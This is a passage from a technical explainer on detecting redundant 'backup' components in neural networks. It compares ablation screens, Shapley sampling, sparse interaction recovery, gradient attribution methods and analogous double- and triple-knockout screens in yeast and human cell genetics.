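It is practical to test every pair of attention heads but not every set, since even GPT-2 small has about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of heads. Searching smaller components is harder still because there are more of them. The image classifier Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters (units that each detect one visual pattern), which form 148 million pairs.

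### What a pairwise screen can find

A pairwise screen removes each component alone and each pair together, then computes the interaction for each pair. In the either-or network, this finds A and B with no prior knowledge of either. When there are many pairs, some will appear to interact by chance. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, about 515 of GPT-2 small's 10,296 pairs of attention heads would be flagged even if no heads interacted.

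When any one of three components is enough, the screen misses all of them. The interaction between A and B appears only if C is already missing:

| Already removed | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

A researcher who doesn't know about C can still create the conditions in the second row by removing other components at random. If each of them, including C, is removed in half the tests, the average interaction between A and B is 1/2. With k interchangeable components, the average is 1/2^(k − 2), which is only 1/256 when k is ten.

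Aghilar and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every combination of their ten heads, but each extra head would double the number of runs. They had also chosen the heads for their known roles, so the search relied on prior knowledge.

Real backups are easier to find in pairs, because they usually compensate only partly. In the IOI circuit, Gong and colleagues' pairs-only score did almost as well as their full score.

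### Averaging over random removals

The Shapley value is a component's average contribution over all orders of adding or removing components, so it includes tests in which other components are missing. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* describes how to apply it to knockouts by treating the components as players in a cooperative game, where the worth of a set is the system's performance when only that set is intact.

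To estimate the value, a researcher draws M random orders and removes the components one at a time in each. For component i, the estimate is

φ(i) = (1/M) Σ [e(R with i) − e(R)], summed over the M orders,

where R is the set removed before i in that order and e is the effect of removing a set. The term in brackets is i's conditional effect given R, so the Shapley value is an average of conditional effects. One pass through an order gives a measurement for every component. In the either-or network each measurement is 0 or 1, and 1,000 orders give each value of 1/2 a standard error of about 0.016.

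If any one of k components is enough, each has a Shapley value of 1/k. Shapley sampling therefore still gives credit to components with threefold redundancy, but each component's share shrinks as the group grows. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* illustrates this with an orchestra, where each string player has a small value because the others can cover, although the string section matters a great deal. A low value can mean either that a component is unimportant or that it has many substitutes.

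### Two tests of Shapley sampling

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single knockouts with Shapley sampling in a network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. They played 512 games for each single knockout and sampled 1,000 orders for the Shapley values.

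Neuron 0, the output for "do nothing", had the highest Shapley value of any neuron, even though removing it alone had almost no effect. One of its inputs excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Removing the self-connection alone did more damage than removing any other connection, because the player then did nothing too often. Removing the excitatory input as well restored normal play.

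The self-connection can't fully explain neuron 0's high value, although Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the value to it. Removing the neuron also removes the harmful input, which is why its single knockout looked harmless. Its high value must come mostly from tests in which other neurons were already missing. Masking would produce this pattern, but Fakhar and Hilgetag do not identify what compensates for the loss of neuron 0.

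They also screened every pair of connections, using 100 random orders to average over the state of the rest of the network. The strongest interaction was between the self-connection and the input. If normal play counts as 1 and failure as 0, the effects are:

| Removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| self-connection | 1 |
| input | 0 |
| both | 0 |

The interaction is 0 − (1 + 0) = −1, the same as for two components that are both needed, and Fakhar and Hilgetag call it synergy. But the network doesn't need the input, and it needs the self-connection only to suppress the input. The earlier cancelling pair had an interaction of +1 because the cancelled signal was useful, whereas the suppressed signal here is harmful. Opposition between components can thus produce either sign. The opposition is easier to see in the table's Shapley values, which are +1/2 for the self-connection and −1/2 for the input.

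The single knockouts that most changed the correlations between neurons also tended to lower the score most, but the changes in correlation had no such relationship with the Shapley values. Because the changes in correlation and the drops in score both come from single knockouts, their agreement is weak support for the single-knockout results.

Larger networks need shortcuts. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimated values for all the filters in Inception-v3, using mean ablation. Ghorbani and Zou stopped removing filters in a given order once accuracy fell below a threshold, since later removals could do little further harm. They also stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a smaller classifier, concentrating the sampling like this cut the samples needed for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000, and the resulting ranking correlated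 at 0.988 with the slower one.

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that mattered for four classes, such as zebras. Removing the filters ranked highest by Shapley value did more damage than removing those ranked highest by single-knockout effect. These results show that the method finds filters that are important together, but showing that the filters mask each other would require comparing the accuracy lost by removing them together with the sum of the accuracy losses from removing each one alone.

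Another experiment by Ghorbani and Zou bears on Wang and colleagues' guess that backups come from dropout. They trained the smaller classifier again while randomly switching off half its filters. Removing almost half of the new version's filters, starting with the least valuable, did little harm. Its Shapley values were also closer to zero, as one would expect if more filters shared each job. Dropout can apparently create redundancy, although McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without it.

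Fragile networks make redundancy especially hard to see in Shapley values. Suppose a network collapses once a fraction p of its components is missing. A component that the network cannot do without gets credit whenever it is removed before the collapse, so its value is about p. An either-or pair gets credit only if both components are removed before the collapse, which has probability p², so each component has a value of p²/2. If p is 0.1, the values are 0.1 and 0.005, a twentyfold difference, compared with twofold in a network that never collapses. Sampling more orders would not narrow the gap, because the true values differ.

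### Recovering a few large interactions

Shapley sampling gives one number per component, so it doesn't show which components replace each other. Another approach is to assume that only a few interactions are large and to identify them from a limited number of joint ablations.

To do this, one writes the output as a sum of terms for single components, pairs and larger groups. Let s be 1 for a component in place and −1 for a removed one. The two toy networks become

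either-or: ¾ + ¼s_A + ¼s_B − ¼s_A s_B

both needed: ¼ + ¼s_A + ¼s_B + ¼s_A s_B

This is called a Fourier expansion. The single terms are the same in both networks, but the pair term is negative for substitutes and positive for partners. It has these signs because the formula describes the output instead of the damage. Knocking out only A or only B has no effect in the either-or network, but their single terms are nonzero because the expansion's averages include states in which the other component is missing.

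Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, recover the large terms by choosing carefully which components to remove together:

1. They choose joint ablations that collapse all the terms into a few hundred sums. If few terms are large, most sums contain at most one of them.
2. They repeat the ablations with a fixed set of components switched from present to removed or the reverse. A term changes sign if the switched set contains an odd number of its members.
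3. They take the switched sets from an error-correcting code, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the members of each large term.
4. They subtract the terms found so far and look again at the sums that contained more than one.

With their settings, this would take about 30,000 runs for 144 components and 40,000 for 1,024. For 1,024 components, that is less than a tenth of the runs in a pairwise screen. The method can also find interactions among up to about five components. However, Kang and colleagues tested it on parts of a model's input, not on parts of the model. For example, it found that "never" and "fails" act together as a double negative in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress".

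*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of runs by about a factor of ten. It removes random sets, trains a collection of small decision trees to predict the resulting outputs, and reads the interactions off the trees. This relies on large interactions containing smaller ones that are also large, such as a triple whose pairs also interact. On two tasks with text and image inputs, more than 80% of these smaller interactions were also among the largest. The method did worse on artificial functions that lacked this structure.

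They also applied it to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, taking three adjacent layers (96 heads) at a time. They measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Testing 5,000 random sets of heads took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor, and they used the results to choose which heads to keep. On 111 new questions, the resulting models were more accurate than models pruned by a method that ignored interactions or by taking the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions within a layer accounted for more of the output in deeper layers.

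Better pruning suggests that some of the recovered interactions are real, but the experiment did not identify particular backups. Three features of the design make the interactions hard to interpret:

- Measuring accuracy instead of logits can create spurious interactions.
- After removing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the others in the same layer to compensate. Each head's contribution therefore depended on how many of its neighbours were missing, which could itself produce interactions within a layer.
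- The other 29 layers stayed intact, so any backups there could still hide the importance of the heads being tested.

The method also did not save runs compared with testing every pair of heads, since 96 heads form only 4,560 pairs. Its advantage was that it tested heads with many others missing and could detect interactions among more than two heads.

Large redundant groups break the assumption behind both methods. If any one of k components is enough, the expansion has a term of size 1/2^k for every nonempty subset of the group. Three components give seven terms of size 1/8, while ten give 1,023 terms of size 1/1,024, with no large interaction to find. Random removals rarely expose such a group either. If each component is removed independently in half the tests, all ten will be missing together in only about five of 5,000 tests.

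### Grouping components first

Sorting components into likely groups leaves far fewer combinations to test. Dividing GPT-2 small's 144 heads into 12 groups of 12 gives 792 pairs and 2,640 triples within groups, and removing each whole group takes 12 runs.

Heads can be grouped by function, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers, but this misses components that do the same job in different ways. For example, Aghilar and colleagues found strong redundancy between a duplicate token head and an induction head, which would belong to different groups.

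Another way to search is to group components that are active on the same inputs. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) groups attention heads this way. Xu recorded how strongly each head focused on a single position in each of 2,000 texts, and marked each text as above or below that head's median. Xu then fitted a statistical model that predicts each head's marks from the marks of all the other heads, and clustered the heads that predicted each other best. To test a cluster, Xu removed it and compared the damage with the damage from removing five random sets of the same size.

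A rise in loss, the model's average prediction error, means that the removal did harm. The synthetic texts contain repeated patterns, and the ranges are standard deviations:

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 |
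| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 |

Xu counts the first four as successes. The strongest is OLMo on natural text, where accuracy also fell from 28% to 10%. The first is much weaker than it looks, because the intact model got only 1% of the answers right. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Its heads formed a clear cluster on one type of input, but removing that cluster improved the predictions. Heads that are active together may therefore contribute nothing useful. Xu also used known head types to choose the number of clusters and which cluster to test, so the search was not fully blind.

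In Pythia on natural text, the right token's logit fell by 3.00, but the loss rose by only 0.05. The loss depends on that logit relative to the others, so the overall level of the logits must have fallen by 2.95. Xu takes the small change in loss as a sign that later layers restored most of the lost output, but a simpler explanation is that the logits fell together. Lowering every logit equally leaves the predictions unchanged and requires no backup. The removal did some damage, since accuracy fell from 28% to 21%, but the gap between the changes in logit and loss is not evidence of redundancy.

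Xu also tested heads at earlier points in training and found that their attention patterns could be a misleading guide to whether they mattered. Some heads in OLMo mattered before they developed the pattern that later defined them. In Pythia, heads that already attended sharply to the previous token could be removed without harm. Xu concludes that these heads had the pattern but no function. In a redundant network, however, other heads might have compensated for their removal.

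Removing a cluster of heads would do damage whether the heads were substitutes or partners, so a successful removal test does not show that they are substitutes. Xu did not compare the loss from removing each cluster with the sum of the losses from removing its heads one at a time. Clustering could also miss a backup that becomes active only after the primary fails.

### How hard the general problem is

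*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that many of the questions researchers want to answer about circuits in multilayer perceptrons are intractable, including questions about which sets of components to ablate. Unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong, no algorithm can answer these questions efficiently for every network. Many remain hard even when an approximate answer would do.

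Suppose a network can produce its output by several routes, each of which needs two components. To eliminate the output, one must remove at least one component from every route. If the routes are A–B, B–C and C–D, removing B and C is enough. Finding the smallest such set for an arbitrary list of routes is a standard hard problem called vertex cover.

These are worst-case results, and a trained network may be much easier to search. Checking all pairs or triples takes polynomial time, though it may still be slow in practice, because the difficulty comes from allowing groups of any size. For real networks, the main implication is that a fast search cannot be guaranteed to work in general, so substitutes may exist even if it finds none.

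Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some more modest questions are tractable, such as finding one component that matters once *some* other set is missing. The researcher puts the components in a random order, confirms that removing all of them destroys the behaviour, and then removes only the first half. If the behaviour survives, they remove more of the list, and if it fails, they restore some. They keep halving the uncertain part until they find a set that the behaviour can survive without, but not if the next component is removed too. For 144 heads, this takes about eight runs.

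In the either-or network, this procedure finds whichever of A and B is removed second. In a real model, removing the component might only be the last of many small losses, so the researcher should compare its effect after the earlier removals with its effect in the intact network. If the effect is much larger after those removals, the removed set probably contains a backup for it.

### Comparing the methods

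The costs below are for GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

| Method | Ablation runs | Main assumption | Redundancy it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise screen | 10,440 | Substitutes come in pairs | Groups in which any one of three or more is enough |
| Shapley sampling, 1,000 orders | 144,000 | Average effects over random removals are informative | Large groups, and any redundancy in a fragile network; it also does not show which components are substitutes |
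| SPEX | about 30,000 | A few large interactions, each with few members | Large groups |
| ProxySPEX | about 2,000–8,000 | As for SPEX, and large interactions have large smaller parts | Large groups |
| Co-activation clusters | 6 per cluster | Substitutes are active on the same inputs | Dormant backups and substitutes in different clusters |
| Halving search | about 8 per order | Removing everything destroys the behaviour | Any group that the sampled orders do not expose |

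For a model of this size, the pairwise screen is a sensible first step because it takes minutes and its results are easy to check. Random joint ablations are the natural next step because they can reveal larger groups, and researchers can reuse the same runs for several analyses. When any of these methods finds a component whose importance was hidden, researchers can use that component as the primary set for a conditional search.

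## What double-knockout screens in genetics show

Geneticists have run a blind pairwise search on a very large scale. Budding yeast has about 6,000 genes, but only about 1,000 are essential, meaning that deleting any one of them kills the cell. Laboratories have spent two decades deleting genes in pairs and triples to learn why yeast can survive the loss of any one of the other 5,000.

### Synthetic lethality and how to score it

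Two genes are *synthetic lethal* if a cell survives the loss of either one but dies when it loses both. This is the either-or network with survival as the output. Doctors use synthetic lethality to treat cancer. Some tumours have lost *BRCA1*, a DNA-repair gene. *A compendium of synthetic lethal gene pairs* describes how drugs that block another repair protein, PARP, can target these tumours while doing less harm to normal tissue.

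Yeast geneticists look for such pairs with a *synthetic genetic array*:

1. They take a strain that lacks one gene, called the query, and a grid of thousands of strains that each lack a different gene.
2. A robot mates the query strain with every strain on the grid.
3. The mated cells produce offspring, and special growth plates let only the offspring with both deletions survive.
4. Software measures the size of each colony to estimate its fitness, where 1 is the fitness of normal yeast.

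If the deletions act independently, each should reduce fitness by its usual proportion, so the expected fitness of the double mutant is the product of the two single-mutant fitnesses. The score is

ε = f_AB − f_A f_B.

If two single mutants have fitnesses of 0.9 and 0.8, the expected fitness of the double mutant is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If its measured fitness is 0.3, the score is 0.3 − 0.72 = −0.42. A negative score suggests masking, whereas masking makes the interaction between two ablations positive. In the same example, the single ablations reduce fitness by 0.1 and 0.2 and the double ablation reduces it by 0.7, so the interaction is 0.7 − (0.1 + 0.2) = +0.40.

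The two measures also differ slightly in size, because one multiplies the single effects and the other adds them. Replacing each fitness with 1 minus the effect of the deletion gives

ε = −(interaction) − e(A)e(B),

which in the example is −0.40 − 0.02 = −0.42.

| Case | f_A | f_B | f_AB | Genetic score | Ablation interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either gene is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
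| The example above | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.42 | +0.40 |
| Independent genes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0 | −0.02 |
| The first loss disables a shared pathway | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.16 | −0.20 |
| Both genes are essential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the last row, either deletion alone kills the cell. The double mutant can't do any worse, so the score is 0 even though the cell needs both genes. Geneticists therefore study essential genes with mutations that weaken them instead of deleting them.

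### Mapping almost every pair

*Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* describes an early screen from 2004 that crossed 132 query genes with about 4,700 deletion strains. Nearly 4,000 of the roughly 620,000 combinations were lethal or caused poor growth.

In 2016, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues extended the search to most of the yeast genome in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. They made about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes, and found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. About 10,000 of the negative interactions were synthetic lethal pairs of nonessential genes. About 3,300 genes that yeast can survive losing individually were essential in a strain that already lacked another gene. Single knockouts therefore missed more than three-quarters of the genes that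 yeast needs in at least one of these strains.

Two genes can have a negative score without doing the same job. *BRCA1* and PARP, for example, belong to different repair pathways. Only 43% of pairs of nonessential genes with negative interactions had any functional relationship, even one as loose as working in the same cell compartment.

Weakening a gene instead of deleting it can also make partners look like substitutes. Suppose genes A and B have activities a and b between 0 and 1, and fitness is 2ab, up to a maximum of 1. Deleting either gene is fatal. Halving one gene's activity leaves fitness at 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, but halving both lowers it to 0.5, for a score of −0.5. The yeast data fit this pattern. In protein complexes encoded mostly by essential genes, interactions between members were mainly negative in about 80% of complexes and mainly positive in none. Of the 97 complexes encoded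 by nonessential genes, which the researchers could delete outright, 20 had mainly positive interactions and five had mainly negative ones.

Positive scores can have indirect causes too. Some mutations delay cell division, which gives the cell time to correct other problems and can hide the damage from a second mutation. Costanzo and colleagues attribute about 30% of the positive interactions among essential genes to genes involved in the cell cycle.

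The map is most useful when geneticists compare genes' profiles. A gene's profile is its interaction scores with all the genes tested, and genes in the same pathway tend to have similar profiles. For example, one essential gene of unknown function had a profile like those of genes that process the ends of messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a gene's instructions for making a protein. Laboratory tests confirmed that the unknown gene has a role in this process.

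### Interactions that pairs do not reveal

Pairwise screens should miss genes with more than one substitute. In the yeast map, members of one large family of transport proteins had unusually few interactions. Costanzo and colleagues expected that triple mutants would often be needed to detect the interactions of duplicated genes.

Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, crossed 182 strains that each had two mutations with a representative grid of 1,182 single mutants. They also crossed the matching single-mutation strains, so that they could subtract the pairwise interactions:

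τ = f_ABC − f_A f_B f_C − ε_AB f_C − ε_AC f_B − ε_BC f_A.

When any one of three genes is enough, all the pair scores are 0, as in the earlier three-component network, but τ is −1.

Kuzmin and colleagues found 3,196 negative three-way interactions among 195,666 triple mutants. About two-thirds worsened an existing pairwise interaction, but a third connected genes that showed no interaction in the pairwise controls. Some of that third may reflect pairwise interactions that the controls missed, since the team estimated that its screens missed about 40% of real interactions.

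Three-way interactions were on average about 25% weaker than pairwise ones and somewhat rarer, at 1.6% of combinations tested compared with 2.3%. But yeast has about 2,000 times as many gene triples as pairs, so Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that the whole genome contains around 100 million negative three-way interactions, over 100 times the number of pairwise ones. They extrapolated this from a small sample that largely left out duplicated genes.

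They did not choose their starting pairs at random. Pairs with similar interaction profiles in the pairwise map tended to have more three-way interactions (a correlation of 0.41), so a researcher who can't test every triple could start with those pairs.

Genetic interactions also limit how many genes yeast can lose. Only about a sixth of yeast genes are individually essential, but Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that a minimal genome would need more than 70% of all yeast genes when pairwise interactions are taken into account. When three-way interactions are included, they expect that yeast might need nearly all its genes to grow at close to its normal rate.

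The formula for τ has a flaw, however. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, point out that it predicts fitness by multiplying but measures the deviation by subtracting. They recommend dividing throughout, with a ratio below 1 counting as negative:

ratio = f_ABC f_A f_B f_C / (f_AB f_AC f_BC).

Division and subtraction always agree on the sign of an interaction between two genes, but they can disagree for three. If each single mutant has a fitness of 1 and each double mutant 0.5, every pair score is −0.5, so the subtraction formula predicts a triple-mutant fitness of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is impossible. If the triple mutant dies, τ is 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5, a *positive* interaction, while the ratio is 0, its lowest possible value, which indicates the most negative interaction.

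Chitra and colleagues recalculated 7,957 triples from a later study of duplicated genes by the same group. They report that about 12% changed sign, but this count includes triples that moved into or out of a middle category of weak interactions. Only 10 changed from positive to negative, and none changed the other way. More importantly, 476 triples became negative and only 91 stopped being negative. The 476 were more likely than chance to involve functionally related genes, which supports the ratio.

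### Duplicated genes in human cells

Researchers can delete genes in human cells with CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place. *Multiplex enCas12a screens detect functional buffering among paralogs* (Dede, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2020) analysed single-gene screens across hundreds of cancer cell lines. Half of the genes active in all cells had not appeared important in any screen. Many of these were *paralogs*, genes that arose by duplication of an ancestral gene and often retain overlapping functions. Dede and colleagues then tested about 400 candidate pairs by cutting both genes in the same cell.

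Genes that single knockouts miss can matter in medicine. *Efficient gene knockout and genetic interaction screening* reports that single knockouts failed to identify the MEK and ERK proteins as critical for cancer cells. Drugs against such proteins often block several related ones at once, so a drug can kill cells that survive the loss of any one of the genes.

*Optimal methods for analyzing targeted pairwise knockout screens* concludes that it is reasonable to expect an overlap of about 50% between the hits of even good paired screens, depending on which genes they test. Kuzmin and colleagues estimated that about 20% of their yeast hits were false and that they missed about 40% of real interactions. If two screens had these error rates and their errors were independent, about 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the hits in one would recur in the other, so an overlap of about 50% need not mean that half the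 hits are false.

*Z-scores outperform similar methods for analyzing CRISPR paralog synthetic lethality screens* found that hits were more reproducible when researchers set the cut-off using gene pairs that probably do not interact. Training the analysis on known synthetic lethal pairs did not help, perhaps because there are too few reliable examples.

### When the mutation activates the backup

The way a geneticist disables a gene can determine whether another gene compensates. In zebrafish, the gene *egfl7* helps blood vessels develop. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* reports that fish with a mutation in this gene looked normal, while a *knockdown*, which uses a synthetic molecule to block the gene's mRNA, caused severe defects. Related genes called emilins were more active in the mutants, but not in the knockdown fish.

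One possible explanation was that the knockdown molecule had damaged something else, a common concern that *Genotype to Phenotype* discusses. El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, tested another. A mutated gene often still produces mRNA, but the cell recognises it as faulty and destroys it. They proposed that this destruction increases the activity of genes with similar sequences. Several experiments in zebrafish and mouse cells support this:

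- Supplying working copies of the mRNA did not stop the response, so the missing protein was not the trigger.
- Disabling a gene needed to destroy faulty mRNA did stop it.
- Injecting normal embryos with RNA that cells quickly destroy produced the response without any mutation.
- Deleting a whole gene, or the region that switches it on, left no mRNA to destroy and usually prevented the response.

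For *egfl7*, the three ways of disabling the gene give three results:

| Method | Activity of emilin genes | Blood vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation that leaves faulty mRNA | Rises | Apparently normal |
| Deletion of the whole gene | Rises less | Pronounced defects |
| Knockdown | No rise | Severe defects |

The second row involves no knockdown molecule, so side effects of such a molecule cannot fully explain why knockdowns look worse than mutations.

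*Transcriptional adaptation after deletion of Cdc42 in primary T cells* reports a similar contrast in mouse immune cells. Cutting the coding part of a gene triggered compensation, but cutting the region that switches the gene on did not. The second cut removed less of the gene's product, so the two are not entirely comparable.

Researchers have reported this response in worms, silkworms, mice and human cells, although *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* notes that they still debate its exact trigger. The response may not explain much of the redundancy in yeast. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* looked for it in wild yeast strains with one faulty copy of a gene and found no widespread increase in the activity of related genes.

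Individual yeast genes can still compensate for the loss of a duplicate, sometimes only in one direction. *CLN1* and *CLN2* are duplicated genes that help control cell division. *Expression Dynamics and Genetic Compensation of Cell Cycle Paralogues in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* reports that deleting *CLN2* reduced the share of cells with no detectable *CLN1* mRNA from 60% to about 33%. Deleting *CLN1* had no comparable effect on *CLN2*. An interaction score could not show this difference, because a pair of genes has the same score in either order.

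### What carries over to neural networks

The conditional search used for the IOI backups has a close equivalent in yeast. *Systematic triple-mutant analysis uncovers functional connectivity between pathways involved in chromosome regulation* started with a strain missing two partly redundant genes, *ASF1* and *CAC1*, and searched for a third gene that mattered once both were gone. It found that the protein Rdh54 compensates for their loss. Rdh54 also bound more strongly to chromosomes in the double mutant, so the evidence included a change in the backup itself as well as in the cell's growth. Measuring a head's direct effect before and after a knockout provides the same kind of evidence.

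Interaction profiles could carry over too. A pairwise screen of GPT-2 small would list each head's interactions with the other 143 heads, and heads with similar lists would be natural candidates for the same group. This would group heads by the effects of removing them rather than by when they are active.

The genetic compensation results support repeating a neural network knockout with a different replacement value, since in both fields removing a component can create a signal that triggers a response. The classifier that Grant and colleagues built is an artificial example of this, because their intervention activated a unit that normal inputs never use.

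The comparison does not extend to how compensation develops. Over many generations without the deleted gene, a yeast strain can change the activity of other genes or acquire new mutations that help it survive. In a frozen network, any backup head that responds to a knockout does so within the same run, using weights already fixed by training. Retraining the network after the removal would allow slower adaptation, but the researcher would then be studying a different network.

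This makes neural networks easier to test. Repeating a knockout on the same prompts gives essentially the same result, so experiments disagree mainly because they use different prompts, replacement values or measures. The freezing test described earlier can also show whether a component's response matters. Blocking the destruction of faulty mRNA served a similar purpose in cells, but El-Brolosy and colleagues had to disable another gene to do it. That gene has other effects, and zebrafish without it die within ten days.

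## Gradient scores and the errors redundancy causes in them

A large neural network can have too many components to knock out even one at a time. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has about 2.7 billion neuron values to test, because each neuron has a separate value at every token, and each knockout takes its own run. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects of knockouts from gradients, the same quantities that developers use to train a model. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every component.

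### Attribution patching

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a component's value changes very slightly. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, multiplies this rate by the full change that a knockout would make:

estimated effect of removing c = (c_clean − c_corrupted) · ∂Y/∂c.

Here c_clean and c_corrupted are the component's values on the clean and corrupted prompts, Y is the output, and the gradient ∂Y/∂c comes from the clean run. Estimating the effects of all components takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass.

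The estimate is reliable only if the output changes at a roughly constant rate between the two values. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), a version of the either-or network that allows intermediate values. Both a and b are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. In the clean run, a + b is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a slight change in either input has no effect. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so are both estimates, although removing a and b together lowers the output from 1 to 0.

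The gradient of 0 correctly estimates the effect of a single knockout here, because the remaining input keeps the output at 1. But gradients can miss effects that a single knockout would find. If the output is min(1, 2a), removing a lowers it from 1 to 0, yet the gradient at a = 1 is again 0. This is called saturation, where the output has reached a flat region and a small change makes no difference but a large one does.

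*Integrated gradients* deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over many points between the corrupted and clean values. If a and b rise from 0 to 1 together, the gradient of min(1, a + b) with respect to each input is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each input scores 1/2.

| Output | Effect of removing a alone | Gradient estimate, clean run | Gradient estimate, corrupted run | Integrated gradients |
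|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a × b (both needed) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| min(1, 2a) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the first two rows, integrated gradients give the same scores as the Shapley value, so they don't distinguish substitutes from partners either. They also don't show which component would take over if the other failed. A dormant backup with a signal of 0 on both prompts scores 0, because there is no change in signal to multiply by the gradient.

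The method also depends on moving the inputs together. If a rises from 0 to 1 while b stays at 1, the gradient with respect to a is 0 throughout. Averaging the gradient while only one component changes gives exactly that component's single-knockout effect, which corrects for saturation but not for masking.

Neither kind of gradient score finds the backup heads in the IOI circuit well. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of the intact GPT-2 small with several such scores. For the documented backup heads, attribution patching had an AUC of 0.650, and an integrated-gradients method called EAP-IG had 0.581. They also proved that such scores can't identify a perfectly dormant backup, which is a reason to expect poor results here, although the real backups are only partly dormant.

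### Better estimates of single knockouts

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe two situations in which attribution patching misses important components, and correct for both in a method they call AtP\*.

Saturated attention is one case where gradient scores can be far too small. An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing its *key* with a *query* from the current position. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and the first leads by 8 points, so its weight is 0.9997. If a corrupted key turns this lead into a deficit of 8, the weight falls to 0.0003, a change of almost 1. The gradient in the clean run predicts a change of only about 0.005.

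AtP\* avoids this error by calculating the attention step exactly:

1. Insert the corrupted query or key and recompute the head's attention weights.
2. Subtract the clean weights.
3. Multiply the difference by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.

For all queries and keys together, this costs less than two ordinary runs of the model.

The other situation is cancellation, which is common in self-repair. Suppose removing a component causes a direct drop of 1.00, but a later layer restores 0.90, so the true total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the restored part by 10%, at 0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which is 90% too low.

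The correction for this, *GradDrop*, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time:

1. Run the backward pass with the gradient through one layer's output set to zero, which is equivalent to holding that layer at its clean output.
2. Record the size of each component's estimated effect, ignoring its sign.
3. Repeat for every layer, add up the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. (Blocking a component's own layer always gives 0.)

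Suppose a single later layer does all the compensating in a 12-layer model. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any one of the other ten gives 0.01. The combined estimate is (1.00 + 0 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.10, which happens to equal the true effect. A researcher studying self-repair should also keep the 12 separate estimates, because the estimate of 1.00 shows which layer compensates.

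Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They measured true effects by patching and counted how many runs each method needed to find and confirm the most important components. Plain attribution patching needed fewer runs than any of the alternatives, which included patching random subsets or fixed blocks of components. The corrections further reduced misses. In one test, the clean prompt paired Barcelona with Spain and the corrupted one paired Beijing with China. Many of the attention components the plain method missed were queries and keys, and recomputing the attention weights accounted for most of the improvement.

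GradDrop recovered a few neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. The three most striking cases offer mixed support for the cancellation explanation. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop helped less when scores were averaged over many prompts, because a component's effects may cancel on one prompt but not on another.

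These tests use the effect of a single knockout as the ground truth, so a method that matched it perfectly would still give both inputs of min(1, a + b) a score of 0. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair may hide further components that their tests do not count, and they expect GradDrop to help somewhat. It helped only slightly on the IOI backups in Gong and colleagues' comparison, where AtP\* with GradDrop had an AUC of 0.665, compared with 0.650 for the plain method.

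### Checking what a ranking left out

Kramár and colleagues also check how large an effect the ranking could have missed. They set aside the top-ranked components and patch random subsets of the rest, including each one with probability p. For each component, they compare the average damage from subsets that contain it with the average damage from subsets that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any missed component.

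This assumes that effects roughly add up. If components interact in pairs, the comparison gives, on average,

single-knockout effect + p × (sum of the component's interactions with the others).

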